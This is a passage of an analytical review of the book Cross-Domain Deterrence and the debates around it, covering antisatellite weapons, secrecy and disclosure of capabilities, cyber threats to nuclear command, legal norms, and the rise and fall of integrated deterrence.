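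Schneider prefers a military that uses digital technology but can still fight without it, which means giving up some effectiveness. Her argument assumes that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, which she described as the consensus in 2016, and that they expect a first strike to work. A government that doubts its cyberattack would disable enough of the enemy's forces has much less reason to strike first.

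### Antisatellite weapons

Schneider sees the same paradox in space, where American forces get much of their advantage from a fairly small number of satellites. Benjamin Bahney, Jonathan Pearl and Michael Markey argue in their chapter that antisatellite weapons are making deterrence less stable. Secrecy is only part of the problem. China's missile test in 2007 and the United States' destruction of its own failed satellite in 2008 showed what such missiles could do without making satellites much easier to protect. Hacking a satellite's controls depends more on surprise than a missile attack does.

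More recent research points to the incentive to attack early. In a 2025 report for CNA, an American defense research organization, Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi examined ten factors that could affect whether the United States can deter China from attacking American satellites. They found only two that were likely to help: the overall military balance and China's growing dependence on its own satellites. The factors that worked against deterrence included the advantage of striking first and both countries' vagueness about whether they would attack satellites. Most satellites also have no crew, which makes an attack seem less serious.

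The ten factors don't all carry the same weight, so simply counting two out of ten would be misleading. Pollpeter and colleagues also think the prospects depend on the type of attack. Jamming a signal or temporarily blinding a sensor is cheap and reversible, and American satellites have already suffered attacks of this kind. China has more reason to avoid blowing up satellites, because the debris would threaten its own. Large constellations may also reduce the benefit of striking first, since losing a few satellites would hardly affect the whole system. Instability is therefore growing more for some kinds of attack than for others.

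Missile-warning satellites are especially dangerous targets because they detect both nuclear and conventional launches. China might attack them to help its conventional missiles get through, while Washington might see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Pollpeter and colleagues suggest that the United States could threaten China's own warning satellites in return, partly to show how seriously it would take such an attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* argues that, for antisatellite attacks in general, it is "almost certainly" impossible in practice to gain major military advantages without raising the risk of nuclear war.

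A shared interest in keeping space usable may do less to restrain Russia. Babin, Gensler and Hathaway (2025) report in *The Anti-Satellite Threat* that Russia's Cosmos 2553 satellite, launched in February 2022, carried a dummy warhead for testing parts of a nuclear-armed antisatellite weapon. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many countries' satellites, including Russia's. Fear of losing its own satellites would do little to deter a government prepared to accept that damage.

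### When to reveal a secret

In their chapter, Brendan Green and Austin Long examine how the United States handled similar problems late in the Cold War. American counterforce strategy, which targeted Soviet nuclear forces and their command systems, relied partly on secret methods of collecting intelligence and transmitting data. According to the bargaining model, this secrecy should have made war more likely by hiding the real balance of power. But Green and Long find that the United States had several ways to tell the Soviet Union about its capabilities without fully revealing how they worked. Using evidence from senior Soviet leaders, they argue that these disclosures changed Soviet perceptions and influenced Soviet policy.

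Their related article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, gives two conditions that help determine whether a state should reveal a secret capability. The first is the capability's uniqueness, because losing it matters less if the state has other ways to do the same job. The second is how well the opponent is likely to respond. Revealing a capability is safer if the opponent would find countermeasures difficult or be slow to adopt them. Long peacetime competition also favors disclosure, because the political benefits can build up for years before any war.

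Canopy Wing was an alleged American program of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those controlling nuclear forces. According to East German intelligence, it included plans to block communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long treat it as an obvious case for concealment, because it offered a large and unusual advantage that the Soviets could remove fairly easily. It also shows that concealment may not last, since the East Germans obtained documents about the program and the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in the mid-1980s.

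The United States also hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s, for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost.

In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air defense communications after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The intercepts showed that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept low-level voice communications was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change in their procedures.

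Deception offers a way around the choice. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. However, the account of the deception relies partly on one of its architects, and the difficulty of building a countermeasure could also explain why the Soviets seemed to have none.

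Discussing *Conceal or Reveal?* in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) similarly argues that revealing and concealing are not strict alternatives. A navy can show that it can hit ships from a long distance while hiding the missile's technical details. He adds that extreme secrecy can hurt military performance, because crews who never practice with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

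Green and Long make a good case that secret capabilities can influence an opponent in peacetime. It is harder to show that these capabilities deterred an attack, since the Soviet Union might not have attacked even without them. Convincing Soviet leaders that their nuclear forces were vulnerable could also have made them more anxious to launch early in a crisis.

Rupal Mehta's chapter is about protecting and reassuring allies, which secrecy also makes harder. An ally can't take much comfort from a capability it doesn't know about, but telling the ally gives more people a chance to leak the secret.

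### Cyber operations against nuclear command

The editors worry most about a secret attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) describe these systems as a chain that runs from warning sensors through command centers and communications to the forces themselves. A hacker could try to blind the sensors, block or forge orders, or interfere with a missile's launch or guidance.

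Suppose state A gains the ability to stop state B's missiles from launching. A has to keep this secret, or B would fix the vulnerability. In a crisis, B takes a hard line because it believes its missiles work and expects A to back down. A stands firm because it thinks B's missiles won't launch. Each side's position makes sense given what it knows, but B is taking risks it would avoid if it knew what A could do.

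Many analysts worry more that a victim will discover the intrusion and launch its weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this plausible but note that discovery could also encourage compromise, because the victim would learn that it was weaker than it believed. They think an undiscovered intrusion is more dangerous because the victim has no reason to change course.

The editors recommend that governments give up some of their ability to attack an opponent's nuclear command systems. Doing so would reduce the danger, but the secrecy that causes the problem also makes restraint hard to prove. An opponent can't easily tell whether a government has given up a cyber capability or merely hidden it.

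The scenario also requires the attacker to believe that it has succeeded. In a war game with 580 players, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, found that overconfidence in a cyber exploit encouraged aggressive counterforce campaigns. This suggests that the editors' scenario could also go wrong if A mistakenly believed it had disabled B's missiles.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the risk depends largely on how a country builds its networks. If a few central hubs control everything, disabling them could make a deliberate nuclear first strike more attractive. If nuclear and conventional forces share the same hubs, an attack meant to affect a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one. Networks with many small, separate parts are more resilient but slower and more expensive. Command centers are the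 hardest targets to hack, but a successful attack on them would be among the most dangerous.

She thinks attacks that undermine trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. Small changes to the data could make operators distrust everything on their screens. The victim would then know something was wrong but not what it was. This situation falls between the complete ignorance that worries the editors and the clear discovery that worries others.

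### Rules for the new domains

James Morrow argues in his chapter that cross-domain deterrence needs governments to share expectations about which acts will bring a response, what the response is likely to be and how willing the other side is to carry it out. He expects any such system to be less robust than nuclear deterrence was during the Cold War, because it has to cover more domains, governments must keep some of their capabilities secret, and they may not know who attacked them. Challengers also tend to stay just below the level that would bring a response.

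Intrusions into a power grid's computers show how hard it is to agree on the first of these expectations. The same methods can support spying or prepare for sabotage, so the victim may not know which it faces. It may start the conflict it wanted to avoid if it responds as though an attack were planned, but if it treats every intrusion as spying, a real attacker can prepare undisturbed.

Morrow therefore recommends the law of war as a better model than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence had to prevent one unmistakable kind of act, and a single failure might have been catastrophic. The law of war covers many kinds of conduct, from the treatment of prisoners to the use of poison gas, and it has survived frequent violations. Workable rules for cyberspace and space would probably also have to tolerate some violations while limiting the worst ones.

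Morrow is still pessimistic that any collective system could manage so much complexity. Secrecy and uncertainty about the attacker would also weaken a system based on the law of war. A government usually knows who is holding its captured soldiers and can retaliate if they are mistreated, but it may not know who broke into its power grid and so may be unable to retaliate.

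## How reviewers and policy analysts received the book

At least two academic journals reviewed *Cross-Domain Deterrence* in 2019. The Nonproliferation Review ran an essay titled *Navigating the new complexity*, and Perspectives on Politics, a journal of the American Political Science Association, published a review online that November.

The publicity for Gartzke and Lindsay's book also quotes Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of deterrence, who called the essays "strong" and recommended them to scholars and policymakers. Publishers print only favorable endorsements, so his praise is weak evidence of how other readers judged the book.

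### How well the chapters fit the concept

The book covers so many topics that some chapters, notably those on Athens, law, migration and linkage politics, fit its subject less obviously than others.

Athens is the easiest case to defend as an example of cross-domain deterrence, since it is hard to think of a clearer military example than a naval power and a land power deterring each other. Morrow's chapter on law is relevant even though it doesn't examine a case of cross-domain deterrence, because a threat works only if the target knows what would trigger it. Morrow asks where that knowledge could come from when governments have no precedents to go by.

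The book's subject is broader than its title suggests. Greenhill's chapter on migration is mostly about compellence, so it fits poorly if the book is strictly about deterrence, but it clearly fits under "coercive bargaining," which is how the editors describe their subject in the conclusion.

Shifrinson's chapter on linkage politics is the hardest to defend. It focuses on political ends, whereas the editors' main claim is about means, and much of what Washington offered Moscow in 1989 was reassurance rather than any type of threat.

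### What would count against the concept

The larger problem behind these doubtful cases is that nearly every real threat meets the editors' definition of cross-domain deterrence. The definition mainly requires that the threat and the act it discourages be of different types, so the threat of prison for burglary would qualify. No case can refute a definition this broad.

By contrast, the claim that the choice of means changes the result could turn out to be false. A researcher could test it by comparing threats to inflict about the same harm for the same offense by different means. If opponents reacted to all of them in the same way, the claim would be wrong.

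Some of the experiments on cyber deterrence come fairly close to such a test. Kreps and Schneider kept the number of deaths the same in their survey and still found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack, which supports the editors' argument. The results of the Tantalus war game are more mixed, because the type of attack made no difference to how often threats worked. Nuclear threats worked better than cyber threats, but that may only be because the threatened harm was far greater.

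The book's historical chapters can show how a particular instrument worked, but they are less useful for judging how much difference it made. Most of them examine only disputes in which the two sides used different means, and don't compare these with similar disputes in which both sides used the same means.

### Stretching the idea of deterrence

Patrick Morgan begins his chapter of the book with the poor record of recent efforts to deter terrorism, civil wars and wars between states, and he sees "serious disarray" in deterrence between East and West. He attributes part of the trouble to the concept itself, which he considers "seriously overstretched."

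If Morgan is right, a loose definition matters in practice, because a government that thinks of all its security problems as problems of deterrence may rely on threats where defenses or negotiations would work better. The editors write in their conclusion that the contributors "by and large" found cross-domain deterrence useful, which allows for his dissent but does not answer it.

In *The Essence of Cross Domain Deterrence*, a chapter in a Dutch military yearbook for 2020, Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and Samuel Zilincik of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic survey how far other writers had stretched the idea. They divide the literature into two strands. Writers in the first keep the traditional theory and look for practical ways to identify an attacker, make a threat believable and proportionate, communicate it, and keep the conflict from escalating.

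Writers in the second strand change the theory. Some reject the assumption that deterrence has failed whenever an attack occurs. Their model is Israel, which has struck back at its enemies over many years, sometimes disproportionately, and accepts that it has to absorb some attacks to prevent others. Other writers count resilience as a form of deterrence, because an opponent may not bother to attack a society that recovers quickly. Others include economic ties that would make an attack costly for the attacker, or rewards for good behavior.

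In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, a study for the U.S. Air Force's Air University Press, Soesanto (2022) raises a good objection to treating resilience as a form of deterrence. Recovering from an attack is not the same as discouraging it. Resilience might deter the same attacker from trying again, but Soesanto doubts that it would stop anyone from stealing data or causing a temporary disruption.

Sweijs and Zilincik place Gartzke and Lindsay in the first strand, partly because of a sentence in a 2016 draft about the "refinement" of deterrence. They acknowledge that the sentence is not in the published book. Several chapters do belong in that strand, and Sweijs and Zilincik draw on them for their own survey, including Schneider on identifying attackers, Green and Long on secrecy, and Morrow on how law could establish what counts as a proportionate response.

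But the book belongs in both strands. Shifrinson's discussion of reassurance and Huang and Kang's discussion of trade ties fit the second strand better, and the editors' claim that classical deterrence is a special case of something larger goes beyond refinement.

Sweijs and Zilincik would prefer "dissuasion" as the name for the whole range of methods, including threats, rewards, norms and resilience. This would let "deterrence" keep its narrower meaning, as Morgan wants. But "dissuasion" would then have the same problem, since a theory of it would cover most of what governments do to influence one another. The broad view of deterrence dates back to at least the early 1960s, when the strategist Glenn Snyder defined it as a power to dissuade that could work through promised rewards as well as threats.

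### How policy analysts used it

The most substantial policy use of the book's ideas is in *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a 2024 study from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute. Arie uses Gartzke and Lindsay's definition of cross-domain deterrence to examine whether operations in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum make nuclear deterrence more or less stable. His wording is slightly narrower, referring to threats and actions in different "domains" rather than of different "types." But he adds a cognitive domain, in which states try to influence how people think. In August 2016, for example, false reports spread around the world that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania.

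Arie sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The United States and China are both becoming more vulnerable to attacks on their satellites and networks, which may encourage restraint. But he also cites Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo, who argue that Russia might interpret an American cyber operation against its nuclear command system as an attack on critical military systems, even if the United States meant it as a warning. Russia could then use nuclear weapons, or delegate the authority to use them, which would make an accident more likely.

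Arie also extends the discussion to artificial intelligence. He expects that an AI-assisted cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system could be nearly impossible to detect and trace in the short time available for a nuclear decision. A government attacked this way would face two of the book's main problems at once, because it wouldn't know how badly the attack had weakened its forces or who was responsible.

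Soesanto's study, by contrast, belongs to a parallel debate. It has a section on cross-domain deterrence but relies on a RAND Corporation paper for the idea and cites neither Gartzke nor Lindsay. The book's timing may have hurt its reception. By Soesanto's count, publications on cyber deterrence in JSTOR peaked at 759 in 2018, the year before the book came out, and fell to 368 in 2021, though some of that drop may reflect delays in adding recent journals.

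Soesanto's evidence still bears on the editors' claim. After April 2015, the U.S. Treasury imposed cyber-related sanctions on almost 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but Soesanto sees no decrease in hostile cyber activity by any of the four countries. In its 2022 cyber strategy, the British government similarly admitted that its approach did not yet seem to have fundamentally changed attackers' calculations.

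These results are discouraging, but they don't prove that sanctions had no effect, because hacking might have grown faster without them. Soesanto also criticizes optimistic researchers who conclude that deterrence must be working because no cyberattack has yet amounted to an armed attack. He calls this reasoning circular.

Soesanto suggests that effective deterrence might require much harsher measures, such as attacking civilian infrastructure, harassing hackers and their families, or even assassinating hackers. He recognizes that many people would consider these measures unlawful and inhumane. Killing a hacker crosses domains at least as much as freezing his bank account does, so Soesanto's real complaint is that the penalties are weak.

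In *Cyber Deterrence Is Dead! Long Live “Integrated Deterrence”!*, published in the National Defense University's journal Joint Force Quarterly, Van de Velde (2023) argues that it is naive to expect cyber threats alone to stop hacking, and that the United States should use every instrument it has, as it does against other dangers. The article cites the book only in an endnote, alongside four other works.

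Van de Velde also proposes a rule about when governments switch domains. The smaller a cyber operation, the more likely Washington is to respond by other means, such as indictments and diplomatic complaints. If a hostile state shut down a large part of the American electrical grid, the United States would probably do the same to that state's grid. The concept needs specific predictions like this. The first half fits the American record, but the second is untested because nobody has carried out such an attack on the United States.

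He is less convincing on signaling, where he disagrees with the book without discussing it. He thinks cyber operations suit the early stages of a crisis because they are reversible, rarely kill anyone and can show that the United States has a stake in the outcome. He adds that an opponent may hesitate to retaliate if it can't trace an operation to the United States. But an opponent that doesn't know who is responsible learns nothing about American resolve. The editors rated cyber operations as poor at warning for much the same reason.

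A 2013 Pentagon war game, which Soesanto recounts from Schneider's research, showed how easily such signals can get lost. One team tried to use cyber operations to hint at its capabilities without appearing aggressive. Even after the two sides had exchanged gunfire and its opponent had lost 20 aircraft, the team still worried that its cyber espionage might be detected. The opposing team did not understand the distinction it was trying to make.

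### The rise and fall of integrated deterrence

Integrated deterrence, which Van de Velde celebrates in his title, was the Biden administration's version of cross-domain deterrence. In a speech in Hawaii on April 30, 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin described it as the armed forces working with allies across all domains to support a foreign policy that used every instrument of national power. The 2022 National Defense Strategy adopted it as a framework. Some experts criticized it as vague and poorly suited to defense planning, according to the United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*.

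Austin's framework has a lot in common with the book, but there is no sign that he took it from there. The Pentagon had been working on cross-domain problems since at least 2010, and the book grew out of that effort. The policy and the book are better understood as products of the same concerns.

Austin called for a mix of capabilities "so credible, flexible, and formidable" that any adversary would hesitate. But the editors' argument about mobility implies that flexibility and credibility often conflict, because forces that can go anywhere can also leave. Strategists who promise both should explain which one they would give up.

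The next administration's National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon released on January 23, 2026, rejects the integrated deterrence framework, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The center, which in the editors' terms prefers winning to warning, welcomed the change because it thought the framework had given the Pentagon the job of coordinating the whole government when it should have been preparing to fight and win wars.

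Allies are also no longer central to the National Defense Strategy. The 2022 strategy called alliances and partnerships its "center of gravity," while the new one tells allies to take care of their own security (Toropin and Bonnell, 2026, *Trump's National Defense Strategy declares 'sharp shift'*).

The administration no longer wanted the Pentagon to coordinate every instrument of power, but it still had to consider how its defense strategy would affect its economic diplomacy. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* notes that internal debates about China reportedly delayed the strategy while the administration was negotiating with Beijing over trade.

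### Elements of Deterrence

Gartzke and Lindsay had meanwhile revised their theory in *Elements of Deterrence* (2024). In their description of the book, they write that strategists have "stretched" classical deterrence theory into concepts such as cross-domain deterrence and integrated deterrence. The two people who had edited the main book on the subject were now making a criticism very close to Morgan's.

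Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in the Journal of Peace Research that Gartzke and Lindsay's new theory divides deterrence into four policies: coercion, defense, accommodation and deception. Pursuing one can undermine another. For example, parading a new weapon may strengthen coercion, but it gives up the chance to deceive the opponent about what the weapon can do.

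Each technology suits some of these policies better than others. Nuclear weapons are good for coercion, and cyber operations are good for deception. Space systems help with accommodation because they make military activity more transparent, which makes a settlement easier to reach in the bargaining model.

The new book also partly fills the earlier book's gap on economic relations with a chapter on trade, which Gartzke and Lindsay wrote with Oliver Westerwinter. Other chapters cover cyber operations and the gray zone.

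Kroenig concludes that policymakers will not find a single best strategy of integrated deterrence. A government has to decide first which goals it cares about most. It can then combine diplomacy, sanctions and military force to serve those goals, but coordinating these tools doesn't remove the need to make hard choices.

Kroenig calls *Elements of Deterrence*, Gartzke and Lindsay's later book, "the authoritative scholarly work" on integrated deterrence. He is not an entirely detached judge, because the book's promotional quotations include an endorsement from him in nearly the same words. Rupal Mehta, who wrote a chapter of the 2019 volume, also endorsed the later book. It received wider academic attention in spring 2025, when *Perspectives on Politics* published a review symposium on it with contributions from Roseanne McManus, Lauren Sukin, Janice Gross Stein and Stephen Quackenbush.

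The revised theory is easier to test than the old one because it links particular tools to particular goals. If secret cyber operations regularly forced governments to make concessions, for example, that would count against the theory. But the revision does little to narrow the meaning of deterrence. Accommodation gives an opponent part of what it wants, and deception may work without the opponent weighing the consequences of an attack. Morgan could reasonably object that "deterrence" now covers even more than it did in 2019.
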